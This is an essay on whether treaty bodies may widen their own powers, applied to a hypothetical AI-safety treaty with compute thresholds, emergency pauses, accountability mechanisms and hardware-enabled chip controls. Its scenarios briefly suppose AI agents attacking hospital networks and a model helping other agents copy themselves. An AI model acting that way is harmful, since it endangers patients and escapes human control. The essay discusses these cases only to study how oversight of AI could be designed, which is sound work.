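When a treaty body does something its members did not expect, its defenders usually reply that those members agreed to it in advance. UN members promised in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so on this view India had no right to complain when the Council required every state to pass new criminal laws. The founders of an AI body could make the same reply if they gave it a gradual mandate. The full argument has four premises:

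1. States validly consented to the treaty.
2. Consent to a procedure for change covers the results of that procedure.
3. The results stay within the treaty's stated purpose.
4. States can still revise the treaty or leave it.

By this argument, gradual change is legitimate if all four are true. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule, which is more than lawfulness. If an institution has that right, people have a moral reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, whatever they think of a particular rule. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason even when she thinks one of them is silly. Buchanan and Keohane set the standard lower than justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

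### Who agreed, and how freely

The legal scholar Besson explains that lawyers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries borrowed the idea of state consent from private contracts. But unlike a contract, which binds the people who sign it, a treaty can affect millions who had no say in it, and some governments never won a free election. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' human rights cannot make an institution legitimate by signing a treaty, because the government is not legitimate itself.

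Democratic governments may also lack a real choice. *Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) gives two accounts of how developing countries came to accept strict intellectual property rules in the 1990s. In the kinder account, they accepted the rules in return for better access to foreign markets. In the other, rich countries replaced the old trading system with the WTO and made the rules a condition of membership, so developing countries could not keep the arrangement they already had. *Comment on Nico Krisch* (Benvenisti and Downs 2014) cites Joseph Weiler's comparison of most states' consent to that of a computer user accepting an operating system upgrade.

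Guzman's two accounts suggest a test for an AI treaty. If a state would only miss out on new benefits by refusing to join, such as a share in a joint computing centre, its consent still helps justify the treaty's authority over it. If the members would also stop selling it chips that it could buy before, it may have signed only because it needed the chips. The members may be right to withhold them for their own safety, but then the treaty's authority over that state has to be justified by safety rather than consent.

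A treaty also commits people who were too young to vote when their government signed. Defenders usually reply that ordinary laws and public debts do this too, and that a country unable to make lasting promises would find few partners. But a new parliament can repeal an old law by itself, while it needs the other members' agreement to rewrite a treaty. Buchanan and Keohane therefore look for ongoing consent, and suggest that members might periodically reaffirm the treaty. If an AI treaty meant to last for decades had to be reaffirmed, it could lose its main limit because one important state hesitated. It would be safer to keep existing limits in force and let only the power to add new ones lapse every ten years or so, unless members renew it.

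Parliaments can lose their say over gradual changes to a treaty. Bodansky (1999) points out in *The Legitimacy of International Governance* that under tacit acceptance, the executive usually decides whether to object to a change. In the United States, ratifying an amendment requires legislative approval, but a new rule in an annex can take effect without it. Bodansky takes this as evidence that state consent is not enough for legitimacy. One reply is that a parliament can control its own government. The German government, for example, now needs its parliament's approval before it agrees to a use of the EU's flexibility clause. This works only if the parliament learns of the change well before the deadline for objections.

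### Agreeing to results nobody can foresee

Bodansky distinguishes specific consent, in which a state accepts a particular obligation, from general consent, in which it accepts rules about how others may create or interpret obligations. For example, a state can let the International Court of Justice hear one dispute, or accept its jurisdiction over future disputes. Nothing in international law prevents states from agreeing to decide by majority vote, so a change that a minority opposed can be lawful.

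People agree to arbitration without knowing who will win, and arbitration would be pointless if the loser could reject any award that came as a surprise. The obvious objection to a mandate for gradual change, that nobody can consent to what they could not foresee, is therefore too broad in this simple form.

A more careful version of the objection concerns the range of possible results. If the owners of a block of flats let their managing agent raise the service charge by up to 5% a year, they cannot predict next year's bill, but they know the worst case when they sign. They would not know it if the agent could charge whatever the building needs. Similarly, a state's general consent covers an unforeseen result when the state could know in advance roughly how far the procedure might go. The German court required a sufficiently definite programme of integration for a similar reason.

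Consenting to one procedure for changing a treaty also does not mean consenting to changes made through another. The parties to the ozone treaty agree on each adjustment, but in *Van Gend en Loos* the judges extended the EEC treaty's effects by interpretation, against the arguments of half the member states. Those states had, however, agreed that the court could interpret the treaty. A defender of the ruling can argue that the judges only explained the original bargain, or that states had let them develop it, but the two arguments are hard to reconcile.

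Some groups also accept losing a vote more easily than others. Bodansky cites the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who argues that majority rule depends on a common history, language and culture, because these lead people to trust that the majority means them well. The members of a worldwide AI treaty would have little of this trust. They might still accept votes on narrow technical questions if they had first agreed on the aim, and states have seldom accepted majority rule under other conditions.

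### How little a purpose excludes

The treaty behind the International Whaling Commission aims to conserve whales so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. In a later handbook chapter, *Legitimacy*, Bodansky asks whether the commission can ban whaling under such a treaty. Its members voted to suspend commercial hunting. Supporters of the ban can argue that the industry has no future without whales, which is convincing while stocks are low. Once a species has recovered, continuing the ban needs a different reason, such as the belief that killing whales is wrong, which the treaty's stated purpose does not include.

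A treaty whose purpose was to reduce the risks of AI would exclude far less. Licensing chatbots, monitoring researchers and rationing electricity for data centres could all fit that purpose. Listing the body's powers in the treaty may not be enough to limit it, because implied powers can extend the list.

Buchanan and Keohane would object to the third premise for the opposite reason. They think an institution's goals may and probably should change as people learn more, so a body that kept strictly to its founders' purpose could become useless. But they want campaign groups, researchers and legislatures to have enough information to challenge the goals in public, rather than leaving the choice of new goals to the staff. An AI body founded to control large training runs might reasonably turn to a danger nobody had foreseen, but its members should decide this openly, and its officials should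 not claim that this was always the treaty's purpose.

### The price of leaving

Staying in a treaty after a change suggests that a state accepts the change, unless leaving would have severe consequences. The draft superintelligence agreement is an extreme case because it could allow force even against a state that has left.

A state can freely choose to stay in a treaty even when it would lose a lot by leaving. It may stay because the treaty lets it check on its rivals, and it cannot fairly complain about losing that benefit if it leaves. Penalties for leaving are different because they can make the state worse off than if it had never joined. A worldwide halt may need such penalties, but harsher penalties make continued membership weaker evidence of consent.

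Revision may be no easier, because the unanimity rule that once protected the original bargain makes new powers just as hard to remove. The fourth premise is much stronger if members can reverse a change under the same voting rule they used to adopt it.

### One refusal can block everyone

Guzman, by contrast, argues that international lawyers give too much weight to the protection that consent offers each state and almost none to the useful rules it prevents. Suppose a lower compute threshold would cost the country with the main developer $4 billion and be worth $1 billion to each of ten others. Together, the eleven countries would gain a net $6 billion. Economists call this a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. But if every country must consent, only a Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off, can pass. The developer's home country would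 lose from the lower threshold, so it will refuse.

If the ten others together paid that country $5 billion, all eleven would gain. But each of the ten may wait for the others to pay, and the developer's home country may hold out for $9 billion. Guzman notes that such bargaining becomes much harder as the number of countries grows. He adds that most people would think it undemocratic to require unanimity for national laws. Buchanan and Keohane warn that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a "legitimacy veto".

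If an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, as the Kigali Amendment does, one state's refusal does not stop the others from going ahead. Refusal is more serious when a single country that stays out could make the rule ineffective, which may well be true of a limit on AI training.

A majority vote might not solve that problem either. Guzman argues that a rule can be worth having even if states often break it, and gives the ban on war crimes as an example. Preventing half of all war crimes would do a great deal of good, but preventing half of all attempts to build superintelligence might do very little if one successful attempt is enough for a catastrophe. An AI treaty therefore needs real cooperation from the countries with the leading developers, and the other members cannot get it just by outvoting them. Guzman's remedy is to give more weight to the non-binding standards of international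 organisations and tribunals, but these would probably be too weak to stop a training run.

Waiting for everyone's consent may also leave the decision to the most powerful states. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examined competition law, climate change and terrorist financing, and found that international law had largely kept the requirement of consent but that governments increasingly used informal and unilateral methods instead, often with a pronounced hierarchy among states. The American export controls that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models fit this pattern. If Barbados refuses to be bound by majority votes in a treaty body, the decision may instead be made in Washington, where it has no vote. Buchanan and Keohane likewise think that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. This is a good reason to accept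 some majority votes, but it does not help to justify a body that the same powerful states control.

### Judging a body by its results

Scharpf is better known for distinguishing two sources of legitimacy. Institutions can gain it from participation, when people have a say in decisions, and from results, when those decisions solve shared problems. The consent argument relies on participation, but an AI body that had outgrown its mandate could appeal to results instead and claim that it had kept everyone safe.

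That claim would be hard to check. If aviation rules work, fewer planes crash, and anyone can look up the figures. But if no AI catastrophe happened, it would be hard to tell whether the agency had prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway. Much of the evidence would be in the agency's own model tests, which it might keep confidential.

Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard judges an institution's legitimacy by both participation and results. They presume that a legitimate institution has the ongoing consent of democratic states. It should also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and keep reasonably close to its own procedures and declared goals. It should give outsiders enough information to judge whether it does so and to argue for different goals or forms of accountability. An institution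 may fall short on one of the substantive tests and still be legitimate, especially if the alternatives are bad.

A secretive institution has been compared to someone who will not let a mechanic examine the used car he is selling, so the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong with it. An AI agency has a better excuse for secrecy, since the details of a failed safety test might help someone misuse the model. But it could publish its reasons in general terms and show the details to independent reviewers. An agency that refused to do even this would have a weak claim to legitimacy.

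### Three changes to an AI treaty

A hypothetical treaty has 120 members and is meant to prevent the creation of dangerously capable AI. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Members can move this limit by a double majority, but cannot lower it below 10²³ without an amendment. The treaty's agency may inspect data centres and report breaches to a council. In this example, every member joined freely, so the first premise is true.

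| Premise | Members lower the limit to 3 × 10²³ FLOP | The agency extends the limit to running models | The agency orders a data centre to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreed procedure covers the change | Yes | No, it covers only the number | No, the agency used no procedure for change |
| The change fits the purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members can reverse it | Yes, by the same vote | Perhaps only by unanimous amendment | Too late for the company |

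Lowering the limit is easier to justify than other changes. A country that votes against it may lose a valuable training project, but it knew when it joined who could lower the limit and how far. Without the minimum of 10²³, it could not have known how far, and the argument that the change is legitimate would be much weaker.

Next, suppose the agency finds that developers are getting dangerous abilities from existing models by letting them work much longer on each problem, and responds by counting computation used to run a model towards the limit. The change would affect many more people. By the figures in the draft superintelligence agreement, a hospital using 32 H100 chips continuously would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year without training a model.

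The agency could argue that a limit on training is useless if developers can give models the same abilities another way. Like the European Court's reasoning in *Costa*, this argument may show that the treaty needs a new rule, but it doesn't show that members agreed to one. Members should adopt the extension as an amendment. If they feared a long delay, they could have agreed at the start that the agency may regulate a new activity for six months while governments consider ratification. The second premise would then cover the temporary rule, because members would have known its maximum length.

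The shutdown order is the hardest case. Suppose inspectors find thousands of AI agents attacking hospital networks from a data centre whose owner will not act. The agency's head orders the owner to shut the data centre down, claiming an implied power to do so. The order fully serves the treaty's purpose, and under the International Court of Justice's 1949 test the agency could argue that the power was essential to its duties, even though members had given it power only to inspect and report.

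In such an emergency, the owner should probably obey and switch off the data centre, because the attack is real and people may die. But that reason depends on the facts of this case. A passer-by who breaks down a door to put out a fire may also be justified, but this does not entitle him to enter the house whenever he smells smoke. Legitimacy in Buchanan and Keohane's sense would require a reason to obey even when the owner doubted the agency's judgement. The consent argument cannot provide one, because members never agreed to let the agency give such orders. If the founders had discussed a shutdown power and left it out, the agency's claim would be weaker still.

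## Checks on a body that widens its own authority

A government can be right that a treaty body has no claim to a new power and still be unable to stop the body from taking it. Objectors in the older cases tried very different checks, some with far greater drawbacks than others.

| Body | Who decides | How rules or powers change | Who objected | Check used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Board of 35, mostly by simple majority | The Board reads old agreements broadly, or each state signs a new one | Iran, to earlier notice of new plants | Iran suspended the rule | Inspectors lost the early notice |
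| OPCW | Conference, by two-thirds of votes cast | The Conference gives the staff new tasks, or amends the treaty with no vote against | Russia, India and 22 others | Votes against the decision, then the budget | Little, because both failed |
| Intelsat | Governors, with votes based on use | A permanent treaty replaced the interim one | Smaller members, to American control | A promised renegotiation | Three years' delay |
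| Ozone treaty | The parties, in practice by consensus | Adjustments bind everyone, amendments only those that ratify | Nobody forced a vote on an adjustment | Slow ratification of amendments | Uneven coverage for some years |
| IMO | Treaty parties, by two-thirds of votes cast | New rules apply unless enough states object | The United States and Saudi Arabia | A vote to postpone | No charge on emissions before 2029 |
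| European Court of Justice | Its judges | By interpretation, or a treaty every member ratifies | Germany's constitutional court | It rejected one judgment | An unsettled dispute over the last word |
| WTO Appellate Body | Three judges per appeal | By interpretation, or a vote of three-quarters of members | The United States | It blocked new judges | No new appeals since 2019 |
| Southern African tribunal | Its judges | By interpretation, or a protocol between governments | Zimbabwe, then the other leaders | They suspended the tribunal | Individuals lost access |
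| European Court of Human Rights | Its judges | By interpretation, or a protocol every member ratifies | Italy, Denmark and others | A non-binding declaration | Some pressure on the judges |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | By resolution | Yassin Kadi | He sued in the EU's courts | About eleven years of frozen assets |

Except for Intelsat's promised renegotiation, founders designed none of these checks for disputes over a body's powers. Objectors used tools meant for other purposes, such as a veto over judges or a lawsuit about property, and the damage depended largely on which tools they had. The German judges could target a single decision, whereas the American veto over trade judges stopped appeals for everyone. Ten cases are too few to show how often bodies overreach, especially since corrections made quietly rarely become well known.

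### Why bodies expand

Treaties leave gaps, and a treaty body's staff or judges are usually the first to fill them. Their expertise gives them an advantage over governments. For example, when the IAEA's secretariat concluded that inspectors could take environmental samples without new permission, a government with no nuclear laboratory could hardly judge how much the samples would reveal.

Members can still correct a body if enough of them agree. *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations* (Guzman, 2012) points out that this may take a supermajority or even unanimity, which leaves the organisation room to pursue its own goals. If an AI treaty had 120 members and all of them voted on whether to overrule the agency's new interpretation, the agency would need 60 friendly states to protect it under a simple majority rule. It would need 41 under a two-thirds rule, 31 under a three-quarters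 rule, and only one under consensus.

Governments often choose high thresholds because they are worried about each other. Bradford, Gadinis and Linos argue that founding states fight over the benefits by demanding senior posts for their nationals, a place for their priorities on the agenda, and votes that can block unwelcome decisions. These compromises later make it harder for the members to act together to control the staff and judges, and the founders end up dissatisfied with what they built.

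Some expansions have the support of most members. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, recall that when the World Bank began in the 1940s, its main aims were postwar reconstruction and private investment, and its founding articles mentioned less developed countries only in a subordinate clause. By 2003 the Bank called reducing poverty its overarching goal. Few people would call this shift an abuse of power, although it went well beyond the Bank's original emphasis.

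### Agents, trustees and monsters

Many political scientists describe an international organisation as an agent that states hire to carry out their wishes. Darren Hawkins and his co-editors collected work of this kind in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). On this view, an agent that departs from its instructions has failed even if it meant well, and states control it mainly by threatening to change its contract, for instance by cutting its powers or replacing its head.

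Alter (2004), in *Agents of trustees?* (published as a journal article in 2008), argues that international courts are different because their judges are trustees. Governments choose them for their reputation or professional standards, give them independent authority and expect them to act on behalf of a beneficiary. Alter argues that threats to change a trustee's mandate are harder to use and less effective. Her three case studies cast doubt on the idea that judges adjust their rulings to please powerful states. Grant and Keohane likewise think that judges may have a duty to resist the governments that appointed them. A trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served the office's purpose.

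*Agents, trustees, and international courts* (Elsig and Pollack, 2012) defends the agent view with evidence from the WTO, where governments used appointments to influence the judges. Later events fit neither view neatly, because the judges were still ruling against American anti-dumping methods in 2016 despite this pressure, and the United States later closed the court. Trustees who ignore threats may therefore need more legal protection than agents do, because governments that cannot steer them may decide to get rid of them.

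Members of an AI agency can reasonably tell inspectors which data centres to visit first, but nobody should dictate their findings. A treaty could separate these decisions by letting the council set the inspection programme while independent officials decide whether a developer has broken a rule.

Guzman compares states to Doctor Frankenstein, except that states know their creation may turn on them. They almost never let an organisation make binding law, and when they do, they keep its subject very narrow. The EU and the Security Council are the only exceptions he finds. States are much more relaxed about organisations that only issue opinions. Guzman believes this caution has gone too far and that the gains from stronger organisations would outweigh the occasional regrets, but he offers this as a personal opinion and leaves the full argument for elsewhere.

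His opinion is plausible for a body that eradicates smallpox, and less clearly so for one that could close data centres. But a weak mandate can cause the expansion it was meant to prevent, because the head of an agency that may only inspect and report will probably claim an implied power in the first emergency. It would be safer to grant a small emergency power openly, with limits.

### Seven ways to hold a body to account

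Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances. Accountability works after the fact, though fear of a penalty may deter abuse beforehand. A check prevents an action unless someone else agrees to it. In the American constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. An AI agency needs both, because no later penalty can make information secret again after an inspector has leaked it.

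"Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics" (Grant and Keohane, 2005) identifies seven accountability mechanisms. The last three columns of the table below apply them to an AI agency and to a court that reviews it.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | Reach over the agency | Reach over the court | Needs a powerful state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the organisation | Staff, but not the head | Clerks, but not judges | No |
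| Supervisory | Member states, often through a board | Strong | Weak between appointments | Often, if votes are weighted or a few states have vetoes |
| Fiscal | Those who pay | Strong | Crude, since a cut delays every case | Usually, as the main contributor |
| Legal | Courts | Only if a court has jurisdiction | Only if another court claims a say | No |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Very weak, since the agency sells nothing | None | No |
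| Peer | Similar organisations | Moderate, if national institutes can repeat its tests | Moderate, if other courts criticise its reasoning | No |
| Public reputation | The public and other organisations | Depends on what the agency publishes | Fairly strong, if judges publish reasons | No |

Grant and Keohane conclude that multilateral organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or powerful states, contrary to the common complaint that such bodies are out of control. But these organisations answer mainly to powerful states. Grant and Keohane write that senior World Bank officials who badly antagonise the US government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. An AI agency might similarly respond at once to the US or Chinese government but hardly at all to a hospital whose computing it had cut off.

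Giving a say to everyone affected is difficult because the world has no defined public. If being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could ask to take part in the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Grant and Keohane suggest more modest methods, such as publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. That would suit a change to a compute threshold, but not an emergency order.

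### Tools that founders can write into a treaty

An AI agency would be harder to control than most of the bodies in the first table. Much of its evidence would be secret, only a few thousand people might understand that evidence well, and the agency might have to act before its members could meet. The usual design tools all help, but each also makes some other abuse easier.

An exact mandate stops officials from claiming powers that nobody gave them, but it also makes the rules easier for developers to evade, for example by training several smaller models and combining them later. As techniques change, officials will be tempted to stretch old definitions. A list of prohibited powers would probably last longer than a list of permitted ones. For example, a rule against reading researchers' private messages will mean much the same in ten years, even if the meaning of "training run" has changed.

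Founders could also require a prior ruling on competence, in which a court decides whether the agency has a power before it first uses it, so that members would not have to challenge a power already in use. But a hostile government could use the procedure to delay a measure, and judges who have approved a power in the abstract may hesitate to rule against its use later. The WHO waited about three years for its answer on nuclear weapons, so prior rulings are better suited to permanent rules than to emergencies.

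If members can override the agency or its court by a qualified majority, a few states that favor a bad interpretation can't protect it for long. But governments might also use the override to excuse their own violations. Members might rewrite a rule within weeks of the agency catching a popular state breaking it, unless overrides applied only to later cases.

A fixed term would have protected José Bustani if the other members had respected it. Fixed terms protect a bad director equally well, unless an independent tribunal can remove directors for misconduct. Experts are also scarce, and most people qualified to run an AI agency have probably worked for one of a few developers and may hope to do so again. A director in the last year of a term might be lenient with a future employer, so the treaty should impose a waiting period before former directors can work for a developer.

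Members who control an agency's budget can stop it from starting a new programme without their permission. England's parliament gained much of its power in the seventeenth century by controlling the crown's funding. But budget control also lets a large contributor threaten to withhold funds just before inspectors visit one of its companies. Members could reduce this risk by fixing the inspection budget for several years and voting annually only on new activities.

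An expiry date would have forced the Security Council to reconsider its 2001 counter-terrorism rules. But any state that can block a renewal can also end useful work, as Russia did in 2017 with the team that identified chemical attackers in Syria. The draft superintelligence agreement has a loophole that lets the agency reissue an expired order on the same evidence without a vote. The treaty should also require a vote in such cases.

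Independent inspectors can monitor both the agency and the developers. The World Bank has an inspection panel that checks whether its staff follow the Bank's policies. For an AI agency, inspectors with security clearance could examine secret model tests and tell members whether the tests supported an order by the agency. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* gives two conditions for accountability, information and the ability to impose penalties. These inspectors would supply only the information. They would also know every developer's secrets, which they could leak or sell. Since they would come from the same small profession as the agency's staff, they might be reluctant to criticise their colleagues.

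The right to withdraw protects members when everything else fails. Western powers wanted the most votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but needed weaker countries to join, so they offered an exit clause, according to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*. An adviser to the US State Department thought the possibility of exit would be "a brake" on the members with the most votes. More generally, *Insuring the Weak* treats exit rights and vetoes as formal safeguards against exploitation by the powerful.

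A member's right to withdraw checks an AI agency only if losing that member would matter to the others. The Netherlands, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, could put pressure on the agency by threatening to leave, but Barbados probably could not. The right would also let a government leave when it wanted to start a forbidden project, much as North Korea left the NPT.

### A thirty-day pause

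Suppose an AI treaty lets the agency's director pause a training run for up to 30 days if the run has exceeded the compute threshold or the developer has refused an inspection. A Canadian company is training a model below the threshold and has admitted every inspector. On 1 March the director orders a pause because confidential tests suggest that the model is helping AI agents elsewhere to copy themselves. The treaty doesn't list this ground, so the director claims an implied power.

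The company and the Canadian government have several places to complain.

| Reviewer | Who can start the review | Speed in a comparable case | Before 31 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's council | A council member | 12 hours to stop a chemical weapons inspection | Yes |
| Arbitrators like those for trade appeals | Canada | 90 days | No |
| International Court of Justice | An authorised UN body | About three years for the WHO | No |
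| A Canadian court | The company | Almost seven years before Kadi first won in the EU | Perhaps, for a temporary order |

Daugirdas argues in *How and Why International Law Binds International Organizations* that international law binds international organisations as much as it binds states. If so, the director can't claim to be exempt from it, but the company still has no international court that could rule before the pause ends. A Canadian judge might suspend the pause quickly, but Canada would then have to choose between obeying its own court and meeting its treaty obligations.

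In practice, only the council could respond quickly at the international level, and its voting rule would matter at least as much as its speed. On a 15-member council, six members could keep a pause in place if cancelling the order took ten votes, but they could end it if confirming the order took ten votes.

The treaty could use both rules. An order on a named ground would continue unless ten members voted to cancel it, and an order on any other ground would lapse after three days unless ten voted to confirm it. The founders would need to give the council this second power expressly. In the Canadian case, the pause would end on 4 March unless ten governments voted to confirm it.

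The director would have a reason to present every order as one about refused inspections. A panel of three judges, always on call, could decide within 48 hours which voting rule applied. The council would have to assess the model, with advice from the independent inspectors, so the judges could work quickly and without much technical help. The company should at least receive a summary of the evidence.

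A longer list of named grounds would reduce the number of such disputes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for universities and research funders, which could halt harmful uses of AI research when predefined triggers occurred. It also proposes collective decisions, appeals and protection against retaliation. These measures would be sensible in a treaty too, but no list will cover every danger.

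The pause would be expensive, though perhaps less so than the company claimed. Ten thousand H100 chips cost roughly $310 million at 2025 prices. If they last five years, 30 idle days waste about $5 million of hardware. If the order proved unlawful, members could repay that from a common fund, though they could not restore a month's lead over a competitor. Being liable for the repayment would also give members a financial reason to supervise the director.

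Afterwards, the council would have to decide what to do about the director. Under the trustee standard, the director could show that the order served the agency's purpose but not that it was within the office's powers. If the tests proved right, members might forgive the breach. They should still either add the director's ground for the order to the treaty or reject it in writing, since the next director could treat their silence as permission.

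### Rules built into the chips

The Canadian company could also ignore the order and keep training. To prevent this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Opening the case would erase the secret keys that the device uses to sign its reports, and could permanently disable the chip.

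In the mildest version, the processor only confirms facts, for example that a developer used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. In a stricter version, it enforces rules the chip's owner cannot break. Changing those rules would require the digital signatures of certain key states or a large majority of members. Governments could also set the chips to block a large training run until several states approved it.

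Suppose five of eight designated states must sign any order to start or lift a pause on AI training. The agency's director could ask for a pause on a company's training run in Canada but could not impose one, even by reinterpreting the treaty. This is a much stronger check than a later review. But once five states signed, the company would have to stop while it appealed, and a judge who found the pause unlawful would have to persuade the same governments to lift it. A safer design would end every pause after 30 days unless five states signed again.

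Deadlock could be even worse than abuse. To keep the devices secure, Petrie and colleagues suggest that each might need a software update about every three months and would stop its chip from working without one. If those updates also needed five signatures, four governments could shut down AI computing around the world by refusing to sign. That would do far more damage than the American veto over trade judges did. Petrie and colleagues' list of basic rules includes one possible safeguard, a set of "irrevocably allowed workloads" that nobody could later forbid.

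Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system of this kind has significant potential for abuse, and they rely mainly on approval by several major states to prevent it. That protects the eight signatories from each other. In a treaty with 120 members, the other 112 would depend on the goodwill of those eight, much as ordinary members do under the draft superintelligence agreement.

The technology is also unfinished. Its designers expect that high physical security and reliable checks could take several years to develop, and some powerful chips would always remain outside the system. A device also can't detect people's intentions, because the same computation can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or exploit it.

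States that make chips could still leave gradually by producing ordinary chips again. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, the agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, believed that racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and valued victory at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives the same limit. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero and staying in the agreement counts as 1, breaking it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. For a government that valued victory at twice the existing balance, breaking it would be worth 1.35, which is a clear reason to leave.
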